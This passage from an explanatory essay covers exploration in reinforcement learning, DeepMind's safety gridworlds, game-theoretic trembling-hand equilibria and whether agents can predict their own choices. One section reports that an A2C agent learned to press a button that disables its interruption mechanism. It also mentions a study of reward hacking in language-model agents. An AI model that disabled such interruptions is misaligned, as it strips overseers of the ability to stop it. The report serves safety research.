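where R is the expected reward and P gives the probabilities of the next situation. This equation is self-referential, so one might worry that it has no solution, as can happen when an action looks good only so long as the agent doesn't expect to take it.

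Singh and colleagues show that there is always exactly one solution. If two guesses at the whole table differ by at most d on any entry, putting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd, so repeating the calculation makes all guesses converge on the same table. The term in brackets needs care, because a small change in the estimates can reverse which action is greedy and so change the policy abruptly. But the value doesn't jump, because the actions swap places only when their estimates are equal, and then it doesn't matter which of them gets the larger probability. With ε = 0.1, for example, the value is 0.495 whether the estimates are 0.5 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.5.

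This argument assumes that rewards and transitions depend only on the situation and the action. If someone predicts what the agent will do and rewards it according to the prediction, an action's value can jump when the policy does, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also covers only rules that choose actions by the rank of their estimated values, such as epsilon-greedy. It doesn't cover rules with a fixed setting under which an action's probability depends on how much higher its estimated value is than the others.

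With a fixed exploration rate, Sarsa converges to this solution, and the resulting policy is the best available to an agent that has to explore at that rate. Q-learning in general doesn't find this policy. Singh and colleagues point out that, oddly, the agent in their result keeps exploring in the limit but can't learn from it, because the proof requires step sizes that shrink to zero.

If exploration fades away, the two rules can end up in agreement. Singh and colleagues call a policy GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if it meets two conditions:

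1. The agent takes each action infinitely often in every situation that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the agent acts greedily with probability 1.

Under a GLIE policy, Sarsa converges to the same optimal values as Q-learning, and the agent's behaviour also becomes optimal. The proof compares the two rules' targets, which differ only when the next action is not greedy. Such actions become rarer over time, so the average difference between the targets goes to zero.

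An epsilon-greedy agent satisfies both conditions if ε equals c/n on its nth visit to a situation, where c is between 0 and 1. The rate falls to zero, but the sum c/1 + c/2 + c/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying each action. The sum grows very slowly, though. With c = 0.5, an agent makes on average only about seven random draws in its first million visits to a situation. If ε fell as 0.5/n² instead, the agent would average fewer than one random draw over an unlimited number of visits, and could easily never try some actions.

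The theorem also requires the agent to store its estimates in a table and the rewards to have finite variance. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the agent can correct any early error, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that chance variation averages out. The agent must also be able to get from every situation to every other. Q-learning requires much less of the agent's behaviour, since its values converge even if the agent always acts at random, provided that it keeps trying every action in every situation.

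An agent that explores less over time adapts more and more slowly if the world changes. Exploring at a fixed rate can keep an agent adaptable, but then it never behaves optimally in the ordinary sense.

### Whisky and Gold

In the examples so far, the agent has no control over its exploration rate. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, presents a set of small grid environments for testing whether learning agents behave safely. In one of them, Whisky and Gold, an action changes the exploration rate. The agent loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches a gold coin worth 50 points or after 100 steps. On the way is a flask of whisky worth 5 points. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the episode.

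Before the drink, the exploration rate is 0.2, so with four directions the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.85 and in each other direction with probability 0.05. After the drink, these probabilities are 0.325 and 0.225. On open ground, a sober agent therefore takes 1.25 steps on average to get one cell closer to the coin, and a drunk agent takes ten. The 5 points offset only five extra steps.

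The team trained Rainbow, a then-recent neural-network version of Q-learning, for a million steps from each of 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow drank the whisky. When they replaced its update with Sarsa's, the agent learned to walk around the flask. The test didn't apply to a third agent, A2C, because it learns a stochastic policy directly and has no epsilon-greedy exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

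Leike and colleagues explain that an off-policy method learns which policy would be best if the agent could follow it. After the drink, the best policy is still to go straight to the gold, so Q-learning values the drink at 5 points without accounting for the staggering that follows. The agent's input included whether it had drunk, but the Q-learning update takes the maximum over the next actions in either case. Rainbow's set-up supports this explanation. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before using an estimate for the rest. With three such steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky because those steps included some of its own random moves, so the team had to cut the number to one to get a purely off-policy agent.

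Here, unlike on the ledge, the policy Q-learning learns isn't the better one for later use. If the designers switched exploration off after training, drinking the whisky would switch it back on. The extra noise is a consequence of the agent's action, so a value estimate that leaves it out is wrong about the world. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) makes this explicit in a smaller version of the test. In that version, drinking the whisky makes the environment replace the agent's chosen action with a random one 90 per cent of the time, while the agent's own exploration rate stays the same. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so this version also biases them away from the gold.

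Researchers have since used the test on newer kinds of agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the DeepMind grids, and the agent is again meant to avoid the whisky. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the agent reads a description that calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and omits its effect on later actions, so the agent has to discover the danger through experience. This tests whether an agent can notice that something has impaired it, a broader question than whether its update rule takes a maximum or an average.

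Another of the 2017 environments shows an advantage of leaving interference out of the forecast. The agent has to pass through a cell where, half of the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. It can disable the interruption by making a detour to a button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. A2C, which learns from what actually happens to it, learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions. An agent that counts interference as part of its future expects it to reduce its reward, and so has a reason to prevent it. Rainbow's indifference depended on how the designers recorded its actions. When the interruption overrode the agent's move, they had to enter the overriding move in its data instead of the one it had proposed.

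### Training with noise and running without it

Designers often train an agent with exploration and then turn the exploration down or off, so it matters in practice whether a policy learned under noise is still good without it. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) studies agents that deliberately look for the best policy given their exploration. These agents treat exploration as a property of the world, in which choosing an action means getting that action with probability 1−ε and a random one with probability ε.

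They prove that if such an agent has found the best policy for its exploration rate, lowering the rate never makes that policy worse. The policy always chooses an action at least as good as a random one, even allowing for later exploration noise, so removing the random draw from one step can't reduce the value, and neither can removing it from every step. For example, the Sarsa agent's value on the ten-step ledge rises from 0.599 to 1. If designers later reduce an agent's exploration, its earlier on-policy estimate therefore won't be too high, provided that the agent has learned the right values and the world stays the same.

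This guarantee fails for the noise that designers add to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. This noise shifts the chosen number by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Shani and colleagues prove that reducing it can make an agent perform worse. For example, a player might throw darts at two vertical strips, which run from 0.5 to 1.5 units on either side of a centre line, and her throws might scatter with a standard deviation of 1 unit. She hits a strip 44 per cent of the time if she aims at the middle of one, and 48 per cent of the time if she aims at the gap between them, which is the best place to aim. If she kept aiming at the gap with a perfectly steady hand, she would never hit a strip.

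Even where the guarantee applies, the policy may be far from the best noiseless one. Shani and colleagues built a version of cliff walking in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling gives −1 and ends the episode, and a few cells near the start give tiny rewards. With their discount factor of 0.99, collecting these tiny rewards forever is worth at most 0.01. At an exploration rate of 0.3, the best policy is to stay on the near side of a narrow passage in the middle of the maze and never head for the goal. Turning off the noise afterwards doesn't help, because the policy still stays on the near side.

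This loss depends on how much damage one random action can do. Shani and colleagues define L as the most an otherwise optimal agent can lose by acting at random once. An agent that has learned the correct noisy values falls short of the optimum by at most εL/(1−γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 if L is 0.01. On the ledge, a single random step has an even chance of losing everything, so L is about 0.5 and the bound is 5, which is useless because no outcome is worth more than 1. In the maze, they reduced exploration where a mistake can do a lot of damage, cutting the rate to 0.1 in the passage and next to it. This helped the noise-aware agents but not Q-learning.

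Q-learning may not be the better choice for an agent that will eventually stop exploring, although these examples might suggest it is. Shani and colleagues tested agents on five Atari games in which one wrong move can end an episode, using an exploration rate of 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing. One of their noise-aware agents beat the ordinary Q-learning agent in four of the five, with test scores of 12,846 against 9,049 in *River Raid* and 2,686 against 1,720 in *Frostbite*. It was slightly behind in *Breakout*, with 392 against 402. The choice of games favoured the noise-aware agents, and another variant of the method did less well. A plausible reason for the gains is that an agent whose training episodes keep ending early sees less of the later game. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best noiseless policy only in the limit, and a real training run stops well before that.

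The better noise-aware variant also has a weakness, because it credits each result to the action the agent chose, even when exploration replaced that action with another. Forced exploration then no longer guarantees data about every entry in the table, since the agent may choose the same action every time, so Shani and colleagues couldn't prove that the simple version converges. They fixed this for tables by also recording which action the agent took, and by using each random step to update the estimates for all possible choices.

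An agent needs to count its exploration noise when it predicts what it will earn this week, or decides whether to go near a cliff while it is still exploring, but it needs to leave the noise out when it estimates what it could do once the noise stops. Game theorists face a similar choice about players who sometimes slip, and in one of their solutions, quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player ignores her own future slips. A learning agent can make both estimates by keeping a Sarsa table and a Q-learning table and updating them from the same experience, which doubles the memory but needs no extra exploration. In the 20-step ledge example, the tables would give the ledge a value of 0.358 with exploration and 1 without it, so the agent could take the safe path until its designers turned exploration off.

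In another of their environments, Leike and colleagues saw a failure that two tables would not have helped with. The agent chooses between two boxes, and an opponent who has watched its past choices puts the reward in the box the agent seems less likely to pick, so the best response is to choose at random. Rainbow's greedy policy can't randomise, so it learned to walk into a wall repeatedly until a random exploratory move took it to one of the boxes. This worked reasonably well while the exploration rate was high. The designers lowered the rate to 0.01 during training, and the policy then performed poorly because it depended on exploration to choose a box.

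## What do small mistakes do in game theory?

Game theorists also give every action a small positive probability, but the players in their models usually know the whole game, so they have nothing to learn from trying other actions. The small probabilities help the theorist work out what a sensible player would do at a point in the game that nobody expects to reach.

### Threats that cost nothing

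Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a café opposite an existing one. If she stays out, she gets 1 and the existing café's owner gets 3. If she opens, the owner can share the market, which gives her 2 and him 1, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

In one Nash equilibrium, she opens and he shares the market. In another, he plans a price war and she stays out. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone in the second equilibrium, because opening would bring her 0 instead of 1, and his plan doesn't lower his payoff while she stays out. His threat is empty, because he would do better to share if she did open. It can still be part of a Nash equilibrium because, in his expected payoff, the payoffs that follow an opening are multiplied by the probability that she opens, which is zero.

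Reinhard Selten's first remedy, in 1965, was subgame perfection, which requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand as a game of its own. Once the newcomer has opened, the owner chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0, so the price war fails this test. But van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, describes a small change to the game. Suppose the newcomer could open either a café or a tea room, with the same payoffs, and the owner had to respond before he knew which. The owner's decision would no longer begin a self-contained game, so subgame perfection would allow the price war again.

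The test's meaning is also puzzling, because checking that staying out is best requires asking what would happen if she opened, and a rational player in that equilibrium would never open. Van Damme reports that Selten responded by treating complete rationality as "a limiting case of incomplete rationality".

### Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium

Selten set out this idea in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). A player occasionally slips, and a slip can lead to any action. If she intends strategy s, slips with probability ε, and after a slip picks actions with probabilities σ, she really plays

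(1−ε)s + εσ.

If σ is uniform, this is the formula for the epsilon-greedy rule, with the intended strategy in place of the greedy action. Game theorists call these slips trembles. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is one that the following procedure can produce:

1. Choose slip probabilities that make every action possible. The result is a perturbed game, in which all the players know about the slips and allow for them.
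2. Find an equilibrium of the perturbed game, in which each player's intended strategy is best given that everyone sometimes slips.
3. Repeat this with smaller and smaller slip probabilities, and see which intended strategies the equilibria approach as these probabilities go to zero.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players never forget what they knew or did.

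In a simple game, two people each choose whether to press a button or wait. Each gets $1 if both press, and nothing otherwise. "Both press" is a Nash equilibrium. So is "both wait", since a person who presses alone still gets nothing. Suppose each person slips with probability 0.01. If the other intends to wait, pressing earns 0.01 × $1, or 1 cent, on average, and waiting earns nothing. Pressing is better at any slip probability above zero, so "both wait" is not trembling-hand perfect.

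Waiting is a weakly dominated strategy, meaning that pressing never does worse and sometimes does better. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) note in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that when two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

### Which mistakes are more likely?

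The answer can depend on the relative sizes of the slip probabilities even as all of them go to zero. The button game shows this if we add a third action, smashing the machine. Both players always get the same payoff, so each cell needs only one number. The payoffs come from a well-known example by Roger Myerson.

| | Other presses | Other waits | Other smashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 | 0 | −9 |
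| Wait | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Smash | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Smashing is never better than waiting, but it can still matter when players make mistakes. We can see this by comparing two assumptions about how the players slip when both intend to wait.

| Chance of pressing by mistake | Chance of smashing by mistake | Value of pressing | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 | −0.0007 |

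Pressing is better only if the other person is more than twice as likely to press by mistake as to smash. Making both probabilities a thousand times smaller doesn't change which action is better, because their ratio stays the same. Under Selten's definition, an equilibrium is perfect if at least one way of shrinking the trembles supports it, so "both wait" is perfect in this larger game. Adding a bad action that neither player would choose has restored an equilibrium that trembles had removed.

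Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) restricts how probable a player's actions can be relative to each other. If one action is worse for a player than another, given what the others are doing, the worse action's probability must be at most ε times the better one's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero. When the other person is waiting, smashing loses 7 and pressing loses almost nothing, so smashing must be far rarer than pressing. Pressing then becomes a better choice than waiting, so "both wait" is not proper.

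According to van Damme, Myerson assumed that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones because people try harder to avoid them. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) argues that Myerson's thought experiment doesn't justify this assumption, because the players in it are passive. A designer of exploration rules must also choose whether to make worse actions rarer. An epsilon-greedy agent draws a terrible action as often as a mediocre one. A rule that explores actions less when their estimated values are low is closer to Myerson's assumption and usually loses less reward, but it relies on the estimates that exploration is supposed to check.

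Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, uses trembles only to supply beliefs. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every decision point about what has happened so far. Each player must act optimally given those beliefs, and the beliefs must be a limit of the probabilities one would calculate if every action sometimes occurred.

For example, the owner may learn that something is opening across the street without knowing whether it is a café or a tea room. If the newcomer never opens anything, the probability of a café, given that something is opening, is zero divided by zero. An agent has the same problem with the conditional expected utility of an action it never takes. If the newcomer opens a café by mistake with probability ε and a tea room with probability ε², the conditional probability of a café is ε / (ε + ε²), which approaches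 1 as ε goes to zero. If the two mistakes are equally likely, it is one half. Either belief is acceptable in a sequential equilibrium.

Selten's perfect equilibrium requires strategies to be optimal while players still make small slips, but a sequential equilibrium requires this only in the limit, as the slips vanish. In the two-action button game, "both wait" is sequential but not perfect, because waiting is as good as pressing only once the slips are gone. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and the two kinds of equilibrium have different strategies only when the payoffs contain special coincidences, such as exact ties.

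### Should a player fear her own mistakes?

In a game with several moves, a player might worry about her own mistakes as well as other players'. The simplest example has only one player. She can take a payoff of 1 now, or move on to a second point where she chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0.

If she makes a mistake at the second point with probability δ, moving on is worth 1−δ, which is less than 1 for every positive δ. Selten's perfect equilibrium therefore requires her to take 1 now, even though the advantage of doing so disappears as δ goes to zero.

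Selten reached this result by assigning each decision point to a separate agent. All of a player's agents have the same payoffs and expect one another to act rationally, but none can control another. Slips at different points are independent. The agent at the first point allows for a slip at the second just as she would for a slip by another player. This version of the idea is called extensive-form perfection because it uses the full tree of moves.

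Eric van Damme proposed an alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984). At each point, the player chooses a plan for all her remaining moves. The plan must be best against opponents who sometimes slip, but she assumes that she will carry it out without slipping herself. In the one-player game, she plans to take 1 at the second point, so moving on is worth 1 as well, and both choices are quasi-perfect. If an earlier slip has taken her somewhere she never meant to go, she must still act well from there.

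The same difference separates Sarsa, which counts the agent's own later exploration, from Q-learning, which leaves it out. But the probability of a tremble shrinks to zero, while an exploration rate can stay fixed. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of slipping at the second point, moving on to a prize of 1 is worth only 0.95, and the prize would have to exceed about 1.053 to make the move worthwhile. If the prize were 1.03, an agent that counted its slips would take 1 now and an agent that ignored them would move on. As the slip probability approaches zero, the range of prizes for which the two agents choose differently narrows until only an exact tie is left. Pimienta and Shen prove more generally, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs. The choice between Selten's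 definition and van Damme's therefore matters only in unusual games if the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero, but it can matter in ordinary games if it doesn't.

Hillas and Kohlberg connect the two definitions to two readings of a tremble. The first is that players really do make mistakes, so a player has as much reason to expect them from herself as from anyone else. The second is that a tremble is a small doubt about what other people will do. A player has no such doubt about her own plans, so this reading fits van Damme's definition.

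### Mertens's objection

Jean-François Mertens argued that extensive-form perfection can lead players to use dominated strategies, which trembles were supposed to rule out. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) illustrates the problem with a short game. The first player can keep a task or hand it to the second player. Whoever has the task chooses whether both players get 1 or both get 0.

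If the first player keeps the task and chooses correctly, she gets 1 whatever the second player would have done. Handing it over gives her 1 or 0, depending on him, so it is weakly dominated. But if she expects to slip with probability 0.02 and expects him to slip with probability 0.01, keeping the task gives her an expected payoff of 0.98 and handing it over gives her 0.99. Handing it over remains better as both probabilities shrink to zero in the same ratio, so it is part of an extensive-form perfect equilibrium.

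In that game, another choice of trembles supports keeping the task. Mertens also found a game in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses a dominated strategy. In Hillas and Kohlberg's account, two people who want the same decision vote on which of them should make it. If they name the same person, that person decides. If each names the other, the right decision happens automatically. If each names himself, a coin toss settles who decides. The right decision is worth 10 to both. A wrong decision is worth 0 to the person who made it and 1 to the other.

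Voting for yourself and then deciding correctly is the only undominated plan, because it never does worse than voting for the other person and sometimes does better. But if each voter has a 1 per cent chance of deciding wrongly, it is better to vote for the other person, whoever he votes for. If he votes for himself, voting for him too is worth 9.91, while voting for yourself leads to the coin toss and is worth 9.905, the average of 9.91 and 9.9. If he votes for you, voting for him brings the right decision automatically and is worth 10, while voting for yourself is worth 9.9.

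If the slip probabilities are unequal, the same argument applies to whoever is more likely to slip, so in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium at least one person votes for the other. Quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids this result because each voter ignores his own future slips and counts only the other's. Mertens concluded that the "quasi" concept "seems in fact far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

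Blume and Meier accept the objection but find van Damme's answer to the one-player game odd. If mistakes are possible at all, they see no reason to risk one when the best payoff is available immediately. They propose a compromise in which a player allows for her own future slips but treats them as infinitely less likely than other people's. They first let her slip probabilities go to zero while holding the other players' fixed, and then let the other players' go to zero. They call the result perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium and prove that every finite game has one, again assuming that players don't forget.

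| Solution | One-player game | Game with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive-form perfect | take 1 now | keep it or hand it over |
| Quasi-perfect | take 1 now or move on | keep it |
| Perfect quasi-perfect | take 1 now | keep it |

The compromise requires each player to believe that her own slips are infinitely rarer than everyone else's, so two players can't agree about who is more reliable. It also can't satisfy Selten's definition in every game, because no equilibrium of Mertens's voting game is both extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect.

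Handing over the task is less clearly a mistake for an agent that explores. If exploration makes the agent pick the wrong outcome 5 per cent of the time, and a colleague would pick it only 1 per cent of the time, the agent should hand the task over. The plan "keep the task and choose correctly" dominates in theory, but this agent can't carry it out reliably. Mertens's objection is strong when slips are only a device for testing an equilibrium, but much weaker when the agent will actually make them.

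### What if mistakes have a common cause?

Selten's trembles are independent, so a slip at one point is no evidence of what will happen elsewhere. Other theorists have questioned this, because an unexpected move may be a sign that the player is confused or knows something the other players don't.

In the café game, suppose there is a tiny chance that a price war would attract crowds to the street and leave each café with 3, and only the newcomer knows whether it would. If it would, she opens. The owner then has good reason to treat an opening as a sign that a price war pays, and to start one. If a price war would be ruinous, she stays out, because he would misread her opening. The small chance of private information thus restores the equilibrium that independent trembles removed. Van Damme gives an example of the same form and reports a general result by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David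 Levine. They showed that every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises can be justified in this way, if players may know slightly more about an opponent's payoffs than the opponent does.

Whether small perturbations rule out any equilibria therefore depends on what is assumed to cause them. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) considers games in which payoffs change slightly and a few players follow fixed behaviour instead of maximising their payoffs. When payoffs are free of coincidences such as exact ties, the resulting equilibria are the same as those Selten's definition gives when each player chooses a whole strategy at the start. These equilibria need not be subgame perfect.

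### Dependency equilibria

Mistakes can also be linked between players, and Wolfgang Spohn based a solution concept on this possibility. In a Nash equilibrium, a player compares her actions while holding fixed the probabilities of what the others do. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) lets those probabilities depend on her own action. She then maximises conditional expected utility, the quantity that evidential decision theorists use.

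An action that never occurs would again have no conditional expected utility, so Spohn defines a dependency equilibrium as the limit of a sequence of joint probability distributions over everyone's actions, each of which gives every combination of actions a positive probability. If a player takes an action with positive probability in the equilibrium, the limit of that action's conditional expected utility along the sequence must be at least as high as the limit for each of the player's alternatives.

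His main example is the prisoners' dilemma. Ann and Bob each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

Suppose both almost always cooperate, and consider two ways of making every combination possible. In the independent case, each defects with probability 0.02 whatever the other does. In the linked case, both cooperate with probability 0.98, both defect with probability 0.018, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.001.

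| Defections | Ann's expected utility if she cooperates | Ann's expected utility if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.96 | 2.96 |
| Linked | 2.00 | 1.11 |

In the linked case, if Ann defects, Bob has probably defected too, so defecting looks bad. The probabilities of the three rare outcomes can shrink to zero in proportion without changing this. Joint cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. This requires only that, given a defection by one player, the other's probability of defecting is at least one half in the limit.

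There are usually many dependency equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium is one, because independence is a special case of dependence. Spohn also shows that any definite combination of actions is one if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. The proof uses the construction in the table, where rare departures follow the pattern of the Nash equilibrium. Some dependency equilibria are very bad for both players, so the concept does not by itself give them a reason to cooperate.

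Spohn argues that two actions can be correlated without either causing the other if they have a common cause. Ann's and Bob's beliefs and intentions might have such a cause. They remain free to break the connection, and would then defect. Spohn had set the idea aside some 24 years before this defence because he doubted that it made sense. The obvious objection is that Ann's choice can't affect Bob's if they choose separately. Spohn and Radzvilas, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, trace the disagreement to the usual inference from causal independence to evidential independence, which Nash equilibrium assumes.

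A common cause could make the linked probabilities reasonable, but the definition doesn't require one, and it leaves open how Ann would know that her defections go together with Bob's. She never defects in the cooperative equilibrium, so she gets no evidence about this. Giving every action a positive probability turns 0/0 into a number, but its value depends on which small probabilities the theorist chose.

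### Trembles and exploration

Trembles and forced exploration both give a positive probability to actions that would otherwise not be taken, and the formulas can be identical. But a tremble is usually hypothetical. In the game with the smashing option, a theorist can consider a player who smashes the machine once in a hundred rounds and then let that probability go to zero. An agent that explores at that rate actually smashes the machine. If the other player is pressing, each smash lowers the agent's payoff from 1 to −9, so both players lose an average of 0.1 per round.

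Some theorists think that mistakes are essential. Hillas and Kohlberg quote Robert Aumann's view that true rationality requires "noise", but they argue that one can sensibly analyse a game without mistakes. If real players do make mistakes, the theorist can write the actual probabilities into the rules of the game. This suits an agent with a known exploration rate. Its random draws become chance moves, and its designers can calculate its best intentions at that rate without taking a limit. In the one-player game, such an agent should take 1 now, because its later slips are a real part of the problem.

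Independence is also easier to defend for exploration than for trembles. A theorist who assumes independent trembles may be wrong about why people err, but a designer can make an agent's exploratory moves independent of the other players' choices by giving it a private random number generator. Other departures from the agent's usual behaviour, such as those caused by damage, may still be linked to what others do or to each other.

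A tremble also supplies no data. The theorist assumes the café owner's payoffs are known and uses them to rule out the price war. If the newcomer doesn't know them, imagining that she might open by mistake won't tell her what he would do. If she really opens on one occasion in a hundred, she will find out after about a hundred occasions on average, and she will lose 1 if the price war is real.

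## Can an agent hold consistent probabilities about its own choices?

The players in Selten's games know how likely they are to slip, so they have probabilities for their own actions. An agent that predicts its own behaviour needs such probabilities too. Some philosophers deny that anyone can sensibly have them while still deciding what to do. Even if an agent can have them, it may react to them in a way that makes every possible prediction wrong.

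### The argument from betting odds

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision-maker has no probabilities for the options she is choosing between, although his later concept of dependency equilibria uses such probabilities. His argument relies on a common way of measuring belief. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 30 cents, her probability of rain is 0.3. This ratio of price to prize is her betting rate.

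Suppose an agent is choosing between tea and coffee, and she values the coffee at $4 more than the tea. A friend offers her a ticket that pays out if she drinks tea.

| Price | Prize | Betting rate | Profit if she drinks tea | Does she buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 2/3 | $5 | yes, and drinks tea |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | no, and drinks coffee |

The prices come from Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), who reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

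1. If she has a probability for drinking tea, it equals her betting rate for tea.
2. A betting rate is a single ratio. She buys tickets that cost less than this share of the prize and refuses tickets that cost more.
3. She can make a ticket on tea pay out by drinking tea, so she buys it whenever the profit is more than $4.
4. Two tickets with the same ratio can bring different profits, so no single ratio separates the tickets she buys from those she refuses.
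5. She therefore has no betting rate for tea, and so no probability for it.

Rabinowicz points out that step 3 works only if she is certain that she will drink tea once she has the ticket, since otherwise she might lose her $10. But defenders of the argument usually deny that people can be certain of a choice they are still making, so he offers a version without this assumption. In this version, she is likely to choose coffee before the friend offers the ticket, but the offer makes her likely to buy it and drink tea. The price she would pay for the ticket therefore can't measure how likely she was to drink tea before the offer.

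Isaac Levi, the best-known defender of the denial, took a different route to it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates his argument, which has these steps when applied to the two drinks:

1. If she is certain that she will not take an option, it is not available to her.
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that she has probabilities for tea and coffee, and that they equal her betting rates.
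3. A friend offers a ticket that pays $1 if she drinks coffee. She can now combine either drink with buying or refusing the ticket. If it costs 99 cents, her best combination is to buy it and drink coffee, which brings her a cent more than coffee alone. She should accept any price up to $1.
4. Her betting rate for coffee is therefore 1, so she is certain that she will drink coffee.
5. By step 1, tea is not available. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every decision.
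6. The principles of rational choice then never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi rejects the supposition in step 2.

Levi does not claim that such probabilities are inconsistent. He writes that a person could have them while deciding, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Spohn argues similarly, without appealing to bets, that a decision-maker picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so its probability plays no part in the decision.

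### Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek

Rabinowicz first objects that the argument about the changed offer would also rule out probabilities for later choices, even though Levi accepts that people can assign them. A ticket on next week's drink would also change next week's choice. A defender could reply that a ticket can measure the probability of a later choice if the agent forgets the ticket as soon as she buys it. She has no time to forget a ticket on the drink she is choosing now. Rabinowicz grants this, and so accepts that ordinary bets can't measure the probability of a present choice. He concludes only that an agent's probabilities can differ from her betting rates.

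This seems right, because a bet can disturb other events too. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek says he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. Joyce, in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), also rejects the model of measuring belief that Levi's argument depends on. Levi says that his conclusion is conditional on equating probabilities with betting rates, so anyone who doesn't equate them can reject the argument at step 2.

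Rabinowicz also describes another kind of bet that could measure the probability of a present choice. The woman agrees to trade a ticket that pays $1 if she drinks tea, without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Suppose her probability for tea is 0.3 and the price is 40 cents. She loses 10 cents on average if she has to buy, and gains 10 cents on average if she has to sell. If she judges the agreement by the worse of these two outcomes, she accepts it only at a price of exactly 30 cents. The agreement gives her no reason to favour either drink, provided she has no idea whether she will buy or sell. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant, so the method has little practical use.

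He objects to step 3 of Levi's argument on the grounds that someone willing to do two things together may not be willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, the woman might refuse a 99-cent ticket if she had any doubt that she would drink coffee. Levi answers that she controls both choices, so she has no room for such doubts. He agrees that if the bet stood alone, she could have a probability for what she will drink, because she would no longer be deciding that.

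Hájek gives reasons to doubt other steps. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet have worked out which option is best, and until then she can't be certain which one she will take. This matters for a program with limited computing power, since it may have to act long before it could prove what it will do. Hájek also considers someone who likes two wines equally well. If she chooses by tossing a coin she knows is fair, she should give each choice a probability of one half.

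The claim that these probabilities have no use is also doubtful. Rabinowicz suggests that a person might save effort by giving little thought to an unattractive option she is unlikely to choose. Hájek adds that evidential decision theory divides by the probability of an act, and that trembling-hand equilibrium requires a player to know the probabilities of her own slips. Joyce grants that beliefs about one's own acts don't help justify those acts, but argues that such beliefs are essential to any plausible account of agency.

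Denying these probabilities would have wide effects. Hájek imagines choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. A probability for her worrying would fix his probability for going to Iraq, so he would have to give up both. And any probability he had last week for his choice would have to disappear when he began to deliberate, even though he had learned nothing that counted against it.

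### Certainty and control

In *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues that you can still make a decision when you are already certain what you will decide. Hieronymi separates the question of whether you will do something from whether to do it. Evidence about how likely you are to do it answers the first, and reasons for doing it answer the second.

In one of her examples, a woman is thinking about adopting a child. The woman's best friend is confident that she will do it, and she trusts the friend's judgement so completely that she is confident too. But she doesn't yet see her reasons the way the friend expects her to, so she still has a decision to make. She doesn't need to forget the prediction while she deliberates.

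Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. A patient with a 30 per cent chance of developing an illness he cannot prevent is uncertain of the outcome but has no decision to make about it. The adoption, by contrast, depends on the person's decision, and she is certain of the outcome only because she is certain how she will decide.

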